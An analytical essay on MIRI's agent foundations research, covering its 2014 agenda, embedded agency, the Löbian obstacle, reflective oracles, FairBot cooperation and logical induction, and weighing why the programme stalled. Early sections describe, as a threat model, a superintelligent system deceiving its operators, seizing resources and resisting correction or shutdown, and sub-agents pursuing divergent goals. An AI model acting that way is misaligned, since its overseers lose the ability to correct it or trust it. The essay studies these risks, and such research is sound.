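# MIRI's agent foundations research and the explanations for its stall

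## The research programme and three explanations of its outcome

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. In 2013 it began a programme of mathematical research that it later named agent foundations, the study of reasoning, choice and self-modification in idealised agents. The research was meant to support alignment, making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The programme produced theorems, new formal frameworks and a list of open problems, but no way to build an aligned system, and in 2024 MIRI parted with the team still working on it. The stall has at least three possible explanations. The researchers may have lacked ideas, been too few, or chosen the wrong problems.

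Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI (2024) recalled that its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, then called "Friendly AI". From about 2006 to 2012 it worked mostly on outreach and community-building.

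MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013. Its strategy for that year divided the open questions about Friendly AI into "math problems", which could be stated precisely, and "philosophy problems", which could not yet be (MIRI 2013). MIRI chose the math problems, partly because mathematicians could work on them without sharing its view of the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its posting. MIRI hoped that the philosophical questions would eventually become mathematical, much as the concept of information did after Claude Shannon's 1948 work.

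### Why theory was to come first

MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the case for the programme in a technical agenda released in December 2014, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The agenda starts from the observation that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system much smarter than people would therefore have a reason, whatever its goal, to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction.

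They argued that testing alone could not rule this out, and gave the example of an evolved circuit. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described using a search algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed that solution. A far more capable system would find stranger routes, in situations its testers had not imagined.

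Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of both the problem that the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system will solve it. The problem could be stated exactly before such systems existed, but the account of a particular system had to wait. They drew a comparison with computer chess, and their agenda was to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Shannon described an ideal player in 1950 in terms of game trees and backtracking. No computer can search the whole tree, but knowing that a practical chess program approximates this search gives a reason to trust its shortcuts.

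MIRI's researchers granted that practice often runs ahead of theory, and that ordinary AI research might eventually supply the theory. But *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the original text, calls it "crucial that the theory come first" in applications where mistakes kill people. The retitled version asks only that "certain theoretical insights" come first. Both versions allow that the work might prove irrelevant, but the researchers thought that failing to prepare at all was the larger risk.

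MIRI later called this kind of research deconfusion. Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) defines it as reaching the point where one can think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Georg Cantor and others have since worked out coherent concepts that can be taught, so a student today is not confused. Soares did not expect engineers to put MIRI's theorems into their systems. He valued logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory. The programme is therefore harder to judge, because a lack of applications does not by itself count as failure on MIRI's own terms.

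### The problems on the 2014 list

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems by four criteria. A problem had to allow immediate progress, bear on alignment in particular, and have few other people working on it, which excluded program verification despite its importance. It also had to be one that people could not safely hand over to an AI system. A capable automated engineer might do sound work on computer vision, but nobody should leave the design of error-tolerant agents to a machine with a motive to deceive. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each topic below.

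| Topic | Question | Problems named in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How does an agent learn about a world that contains it, and how do we score its success there? | Naturalized induction; ontology identification |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a deterministic agent took an action that it does not in fact take? | Theory of counterfactuals; logical counterfactuals |
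| Logical uncertainty | How should a reasoner assign probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that it has not yet computed or proved? | Impossible possibilities; logical priors |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor whose actions it is not clever enough to predict? | Vingean reflection; the Löbian obstacle |
| Error-tolerant design | What kind of reasoning leaves an agent open to correction? | Corrigibility; utility indifference; domesticity |
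| Value specification | How can a system learn what its operators want? | Multi-level world-models; ambiguity identification; operator modelling; normative uncertainty |

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a model that describes the world in other terms. For example, programmers might give an agent the goal of making as much diamond as possible and define diamond by an arrangement of atoms. If the agent's best model of the world is a computer program, or a theory of quantum physics with no atoms in the original sense, the agent needs some way to locate diamond in that model. A similar gap arises in value specification. A system trained on scenes of happy people labelled good may classify simple animatronic figures with happy faces as good too, because the training data doesn't distinguish them from happy people. "Ambiguity identification"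 is the task of detecting such a gap and asking the operators about it.

The first four topics all concern the challenge of designing an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all. Soares and Fallenstein gave this challenge the most space because it offered the most questions they could make progress on immediately. They acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty can look like general AI theory, and that a more intuitive list would put more weight on constraining AI systems or on value learning. They argued that without such theory, engineers would have to judge the safety of practical systems by intuition. This argument is fair, but it leaves open whether the tractable problems were also the most important.

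### Embedded agency

By late 2018 MIRI researchers were describing most of these problems as aspects of a single situation, which they called embedded agency. The survey *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which first appeared online in 2018, introduces it through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is an embedded agent, inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, is smaller than her world, can alter herself and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

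Existing theory describes agents like Alexei well. In Marcus Hutter's model AIXI, an ideal agent considers every computable environment, weights each program *q* that could generate its observations by 2 to the power of minus the length of *q*, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer can run AIXI. It is also, in effect, larger than any environment it reasons about, whereas an embedded agent cannot be larger than its environment because it is part of that environment. Demski and Garrabrant divide the problem of embedded agency into four subproblems, which they warn overlap heavily.

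Decision theory asks how an embedded agent can compare its options. In one example, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. If the agent knows its own program, it may know that it will take the ten. To work out what would happen if it took the five, it divides the probability that it takes the five and gets a given outcome by the probability that it takes the five. Both are zero, so the result is undefined. Adding a small chance of random error removes the zero but doesn't make the answer sensible. The agent may then avoid an option because it expects to take it only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. People take the ten without trouble, so they must be doing something that the formal theory does not capture. Demski and Garrabrant used the case to expose a confusion about what a choice is, not to predict how future machines would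 behave.

The problem of embedded world-models arises because an agent cannot hold a full copy of a world that includes the agent. For example, a mapmaker might want to draw the final route of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, because the map is part of the world it describes. An agent smaller than its world has trouble even when nobody is trying to prove it wrong. Standard Bayesian learning starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that fit the evidence, and many of its guarantees assume that the set includes the truth. If it does not, the learner's predictions can still compete with those of its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may oscillate for ever and its estimates may be arbitrarily bad.

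Demski and Garrabrant use "robust delegation" for the problem an agent faces when it builds a more intelligent successor or improves itself. The agent needs grounds to trust the successor's reasoning, while the successor has to learn the goals of an agent that is slower, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Someone who hires a lawyer faces a mild form of this problem, because they cannot check the work of a person who understands the law far better. Robust delegation includes value learning and corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept shutdown or correction without resisting or manipulating its overseers.

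Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within an agent. For example, someone who wants to save the world may decide to make money first and set up a department that cares about nothing else. The department then proposes plans that look merely profitable but would wreck the world. An AI system could create such a part by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of programs can turn up a program that runs searches toward its own goal. The 2014 agenda has no topic of this name. Subsystem alignment is the subproblem most clearly linked to machine learning. Soares worried in 2018 that gradient descent, the usual training method, would produce systems whose internal targets differ from those they were trained on.

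### Two programmes, 2013 to 2024

The Agent Foundations agenda began with few people. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended that year's five workshops. Fifteen of them had doctorates and three were university faculty. At the end of the year MIRI had five full-time staff, one of whom, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. The workshops produced results and candidates for hire, but newcomers later did less independent work than MIRI had hoped.

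The engineering programme that MIRI announced in 2017 (the 2017 programme) was separate from the agent foundations work, which MIRI (2017) said would continue alongside it. The 2017 programme involved writing software to test ideas and looking for foundations for AI other than gradient descent, and MIRI kept most of it private. It shared the aim of deconfusion and some of the same people with the agent foundations work. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a separate agenda for machine-learning systems, which covered eight research areas and belongs to neither programme. MIRI adopted the title "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to help distinguish that agenda from the machine-learning one.

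| Date | Agent Foundations agenda | 2017 programme and MIRI's wider strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Workshops begin in earnest; a paper on self-modifying agents appears in June | MIRI cuts back outreach in favour of research |
| December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein release the agenda | |
| July 2016 | The agenda takes its present title | MIRI plans parallel work on machine-learning systems |
| 2017 | Work continues, no longer as MIRI's main focus | The engineering-heavy programme begins |
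| Late 2018 | Demski and Garrabrant publish "Embedded Agency" online | Soares describes the new work in outline and announces that most results will stay private |
| December 2020 | MIRI singles out two new public frameworks, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism | Soares judges that the 2017 programme has "largely failed" |
| 2021–2022 | The team keeps its size, and MIRI makes no effort to expand it | MIRI gives the 2017 programme smaller-scale support and searches for new plans |
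| 2023 | | Policy and communications become MIRI's priority |
| June 2024 | The team leaves MIRI | |

The December 2020 verdict concerned the 2017 programme. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported it under a heading about the directions begun in 2017 and presented the two public frameworks separately. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise announced a retreat only from the directions described in 2018. The Agent Foundations team continued for another three and a half years. When the team left, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

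### Insight, labour or the wrong problems

Research is insight-limited when missing ideas hold it back, and adding more researchers of the same kind would help little. It is labour-limited when it has too few researchers or hours, and adding more would bring steady progress. Mistaken problem choice means working on questions whose answers would not have helped align the AI systems that people actually built.

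Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, addressed the first two explanations in a 2018 post. He wrote that MIRI had only known how to speed up its earlier research by adding an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers could speed up the new programme. He also expected that stating the alignment problem precisely would be serial work, because some confusions could not be tackled until others were resolved. On his account, Agent Foundations was limited more by insight and the 2017 programme more by labour. However, the post was a recruiting appeal, and outsiders could not check his claim about the new programme because the work was private.

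If missing ideas were the obstacle, extra staff should have changed the pace very little. Advances should come at irregular intervals, each starting with a new concept that leads to a burst of results before progress stops again. Few easy problems should remain untried, because capable people will have already attempted most of the open problems and got stuck. This explanation has little bearing on whether solved problems prove useful, since rare ideas can also be valuable.

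A shortage of labour would produce different evidence. Output should rise and fall with the number of people working, and results should arrive fairly evenly. There should be a backlog of clearly stated problems that nobody has had time for, some of which a competent newcomer could solve within months. Solved problems might go unused simply because nobody was free to simplify the result or try it on a real system.

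Staff numbers and timing are little help in testing the explanation that MIRI chose the wrong problems. A larger team might prove theorems faster, and there might be plenty of easy problems, without any gain for alignment. The evidence has to come from the problems that were solved. If people who build or oversee AI systems understand a result and it still changes nothing they do, that counts against the choice of problem, though it is weaker evidence if they have never heard of the result.

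Defenders of the research have not agreed on what it was for, and whether it was useful depends on its purpose. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four justifications. The most modest is incidental utility, which means that the work helps somewhat with understanding safety, with no claim that it matters more than other research. Deconfusion aims at clearer thinking, which need not end in an exact theory. Precise specification requires a theory good enough to build at least one advanced system that we understand. Prediction requires a theory that lets us predict how any advanced system will behave, including one built by methods we do not understand. A result could succeed by the first standard and fail by the last, so critics who call the choice of research a mistake need to specify which standard they are applying.

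The three explanations can all be true, since a group can be short of ideas and people while also working on the wrong question. Adding people may also bring more ideas, if they think differently from those already there. A reader who replied to MIRI's 2024 strategy made this argument, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions. What a field lacks can also change over time. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations on electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell found the mathematics for them, and after that the field had work for many people.

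The reason MIRI gave in 2024 doesn't settle the matter either, because research can be too slow for a deadline whether it lacks ideas or staff. Nobody tried the most direct test, which was to greatly expand the Agent Foundations team in its last years. The answer may also differ from problem to problem. Logical uncertainty had a major result in 2016, but the agenda included only a partial solution to the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about.

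## Can an agent trust its own successor?

A program that can rewrite itself needs a way to tell good rewrites from bad ones. In the 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for an agent that acts only on proof. The agent tries to build a successor that reasons as it does. A property "tiles" if each version of the agent passes it on to the next, like a pattern repeating across a tiled floor. Since the agent cannot predict what a cleverer successor will do, it has to rely on general facts about the successor, such as that it also acts only on proof.

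That fact looks like enough. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the agent from using it.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent with a default action, which might be to do nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes another action together with a formal proof that this action is at least as good as the default. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default if it is not. The proofs use a fixed theory *T*, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who believes that *T* proves only true statements can see that this agent will do at least as well as the default.

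Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, whose proofs use a theory *T′*. The agent then needs a proof in *T* that the successor will do no worse than the default.

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that it will either take the default action or take an action that *T′* proves to be at least as good.
2. If the successor takes the default, nothing is lost.
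3. Otherwise, the agent has to get from "*T′* proves that this action is good" to "this action is good". For that it needs the principle that whatever *T′* proves is true.
4. If the successor uses the same theory as the agent, *T* has to contain this principle about itself. For every statement φ it must prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ", which logicians write as □φ → φ.

Löb's theorem makes the fourth step disastrous. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then it also proves φ.

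The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to *T*. The enlarged system can prove that *T* does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if *T* does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to *T* produces no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means "not φ" contradicts *T*, so *T* proves φ.

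A theory that asserts its own soundness for every statement therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1. An agent using such a theory could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so its verifier would approve any action. ZFC does not assert its own soundness, so an agent that uses ZFC avoids this problem but cannot approve the successor by this argument, even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

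Fallenstein and Soares found the same obstacle in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine has a further difficulty because it must prove that rewriting is strictly better than carrying on as it is. It cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent, and an inconsistent verifier might accept any policy, which by luck could be the best one. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite would do better.

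### Three generations

The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker theory than its builder's. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same axioms about *T*₁. Imagine three generations of a program that controls a pump and leaves it alone by default.

- The grandchild uses *T*₀. It changes the pump's speed only if *T*₀ proves that the change is at least as good as leaving the pump alone.
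- The parent uses *T*₁. It reads the grandchild's code and sees that any change will come with a proof in *T*₀. One of the parent's axioms is that such proofs are correct, so it can approve the grandchild.
- The grandparent uses *T*₂. It knows that the parent will build something only with a proof in *T*₁, and its own axioms state that those proofs are correct. It can approve the parent without knowing anything about the grandchild.

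The grandchild then wants to move to a faster computer and change nothing else. The copy would use *T*₀, which contains no axiom about its own soundness, so the grandchild cannot justify the move. In Fallenstein and Soares's version of the example, the first agent starts with *T*₇ and gets seven rewrites. Starting with a larger number allows more rewrites, but still finitely many, and even the most trivial rewrite uses one up. Each generation can also prove less than the one that built it.

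### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next sound, so that the agent never runs out of successors. These theories are consistent but unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements. Fallenstein points out the unsoundness in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop.

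The procrastination paradox shows how an agent can go wrong by trusting its successor. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

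Any agent that trusts its later self enough can reason this way, whether or not it uses formal proof. An agent that uses ZFC escapes the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from justifying waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares write that a good solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

Several attempts failed this test. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz drafted a system that reasons about itself with probabilities instead of proofs. The next year Fallenstein showed that almost the same paradox arises in that system.

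At the same December 2013 workshop, Christiano and Fallenstein produced the most successful repair in the logical line of work, an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory can rely on the next one's proofs, but only for statements of the form "for every time *t*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "Up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world" qualifies if the environment is computable. "The button will be pressed at some time" does not, because no finite amount of checking could refute it, so the agent cannot use it to justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that discount future rewards, giving less weight to later ones. These agents can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. The method does not help an agent that cares whether something ever happens.

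Some readers doubted that the paradox matters. In the discussion under the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one pointed out that the button does get pressed if the chain of agents ends, as it must in a finite universe. Another found it unreasonable to demand correct answers in infinite decision problems, since so many reasoning systems fail on them. The reply was that a person sees at once that the button has to be pressed now, so a theory that misses this fails to capture how people reason. The doubters are probably right that no real machine will wait forever, but the paradox is still a useful test because it exposes systems of trust that allow false conclusions.

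### Reflective oracles

Self-reference causes trouble even when an agent only wants to predict another agent. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. They can't both predict each other correctly and play to win, because whatever the two choices are, the losing player would have done better by switching. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, both loop forever.

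*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by introducing chance. Its oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

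A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If 1 − *x* is more than one half, the oracle must always answer yes, so *x* is 1 and 1 − *x* is 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − *x* is less than one half, the oracle must always answer no, which leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent value is one half, which is a fixed point because *x* and 1 − *x* are then equal. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle meets the conditions for all such programs at once.

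An agent can ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected utility and follow the answer. When several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle. Each player is just another program in the environment, which suits the problem of embedded agency, whereas game theory normally starts with a list of players.

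Reflective oracles remove the liar paradox but not the procrastination paradox. The forum post describes an endless line of agents, each of which must press a button unless it is certain that a later agent will. The oracle has to assign probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed. That probability is consistent with no agent ever pressing it, because each agent's certainty depends on the next agent's. Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals on which sufficiently late actions have little effect, which is close to the restriction in the logical repair.

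The work on oracles advanced most in game theory. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses them on a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. A player who learns by Bayesian updating will come to predict the other players if the player's initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies they actually use. If the others also learn this way, the set of strategies that everyone considers possible has to include the best responses to beliefs about that set. Small sets with this property are easy to find. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. For larger sets, earlier work had mostly produced impossibility results.

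Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein published a first solution in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended it, and their set includes every computable strategy. They proved that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium. Players who do not know the game get close to one by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to one's belief in it and acting as if it were true. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations to them but can never compute how close the current one is. One application is an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy. Idealised agents can therefore predict their equals without contradiction, but an agent that can predict its successor may still lack good reason to approve it.

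### The same theorem as a tool

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but whatever the other does, each does better by defecting. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself form a cooperative equilibrium, but a fragile one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect.

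*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analysed a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, each one's choice depends on the other's, so the outcome is not obvious. Vladimir Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

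1. By the first program's code, if PA proves B, then A is true. By the second program's code, if PA proves A, then B is true.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so both are true. PA can follow this argument, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate.

The agent with a successor and the FairBots both use statements of the form □φ → φ. The agent needs this to hold for every φ, including false ones, and so ends up with proofs of falsehoods. The FairBots need it only when φ says that they will cooperate, and their code makes that instance true because finding the proof causes them to cooperate. In the procrastination paradox, by contrast, an argument that the button will be pressed gives the agent a reason not to press it.

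FairBot also works between programs written in different languages, and even between some that use different formal systems. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom when its opponent is FairBot, because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only if PA does not falsely prove that the program will cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it. But Barasz and colleagues ran into several obstacles when they looked for a sense in which any such program is best.

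The result is still in use. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again in an appendix. Another forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, applies a similar idea to successors. An agent X accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X can accept an exact copy of itself, since a copy can't lose sooner. If X cannot lose in one step, neither can Y, so X cannot lose in two steps by choosing Y, and so on. This approach handles only the goal of never losing, and it works only if PA is sound. The designers have to believe that PA is sound because the agent cannot prove it.

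### Demski's research on trust

After leaving MIRI, Abram Demski described tiling as his main research programme. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he framed the underlying question more broadly as one of when one intelligence can trust another. When a reader asked whether tiling amounts to accurate copying, Demski replied that the difficulty is in trusting something that is at least as intelligent as oneself and that one cannot predict in detail.

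*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify it in certain ways, it would not want to. The definition applies to an AI system and its successor, but also to people and the AI systems they build, and whether people can trust those systems in this sense is a version of the alignment problem. The definition also covers part of corrigibility, because an AI system that trusts people would not want to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

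Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove a tiling result. Demski and colleagues proved several for updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. Their agents maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, deciding in advance how to respond to every possible observation. If outcomes depend only on the agent's behaviour, not its code, then any policy involving self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues found the result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, and no version of it has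 to trust another.

Another of their theorems covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will do. This is much closer to the original problem, but the theorem needs five assumptions, and two of them are severe. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation, and it may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A set of notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption and finds that an error in the estimate passes into the conclusion without growing, though it still has to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

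A realistic agent would also be uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, which includes a form of self-trust. But it fits badly with an updateless agent, because such an agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. A statement describing the inductor's complete state of belief is also longer than any statement to which it has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification that addresses the length problem. On the remaining problems, Demski and colleagues had conjectures but no theorem.

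A comment on Demski's *seeking collaborators* questions how much of this is necessary. The commenter accepts that the Löbian obstacle matters for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but suggests that a very capable system with more limited uses could run on a fixed learning algorithm. Its good properties might then be easier to establish. The original idea still has some appeal outside this group. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each change.

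### Twelve years of work

At least 20 people contributed to these results between 2013 and 2025, but much of the early work depended on a few of them. Fallenstein wrote or co-wrote the workshop note and the papers on FairBot, self-reference and reflective oracles. Fallenstein and Soares also wrote a technical report on Vingean reflection, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced that January. Of the four researchers behind the 2025 work on oracles, only Taylor had co-written the original paper.

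The history partly supports both the insight and the labour explanations. The procrastination paradox recurred when researchers moved from proofs to probabilities and then to oracles, which suggests that they lacked an idea and not just time. In support of the labour explanation, updateless decision theory dates from 2009 and Armstrong's observation from 2013, yet Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for the theory before their own. A larger team would not have needed long to find their simplest proof. Others may have thought of it and considered it too easy to publish.

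The sound infinite chain solves the problem for agents that reason by proof and discount the future. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues still had no comparable result for an agent that is uncertain about its own calculations, and they did not know how to define what such an agent observes when it learns something just by thinking.

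## Logical uncertainty and the logical induction result

An agent can change its beliefs by thinking, without observing anything new, and standard probability theory cannot describe this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will output. In the first case, they know the program but not its input, which depends on a coin toss they didn't see, so thinking harder will not help. In the second case, called logical uncertainty, they know that the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but they have not had time to work it out.

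It seems reasonable to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 before doing the calculation, but probability theory doesn't allow this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because in logic anything implies a true statement of arithmetic. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same rule forces the probability down to zero.

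The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 proposed relaxing the rule until someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but does not specify what probability B should have until then.

### Attempts before 2016

In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities on the sentences of a logical language. Theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Only a reasoner who has already worked out every theorem can meet these conditions, so they give no guidance to one who hasn't. Gaifman also wanted a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law, with no exceptions, to approach certainty that the law holds.

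Abram Demski's 2012 paper on logical priors gave a computable method for assigning probabilities that become coherent in the limit. But a reasoner can satisfy a condition on the limit and still have absurd beliefs for any finite length of time. Until a program finishes, the reasoner might be certain that it will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1. Demski's method did not guarantee that beliefs become sensible before the proofs are found, which Garrabrant and his co-authors later wanted.

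In 2013, Marcus Hutter and three colleagues defined a probability distribution that met Gaifman's demand about general laws. Will Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no computer program can approximate it. More generally, no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also satisfy Gaifman's demand. Philosophers of science face a similar conflict. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that the axioms Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed for inductive reasoning rule out having both a language rich enough for scientific hypotheses and probabilities that are accessible to a reasoner. It traces the conflict to one of Gaifman's conditions.

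The last attempt began with sentences that look random. Ackermann's function grows so quickly that nobody can compute the first digit of its later values. By Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1 (more exactly, the base-10 logarithm of 2). A good reasoner with no better information should therefore assign a probability of about 30% to the claim that a late value of the function begins with a 1. Garrabrant turned this into the Benford test, in which an algorithm has limited time each day to assign a probability to the next sentence on a list. Suppose no sufficiently fast program can distinguish the pattern of true and false among some of those sentences from a random one. To pass, the algorithm's probabilities for those sentences must approach the fraction that are true.

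By March 2015 he had an algorithm that passed, though the probability it gave to any single sentence might never converge. MIRI's researchers now had one method that was coherent in the limit and another that handled apparent randomness, but none that did both.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by treating probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. The reasoner posts a list of prices every day and has to buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" outputs theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most *n* characters.

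A trader is a program that writes an order each day to buy or sell shares. Its order can depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its order for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

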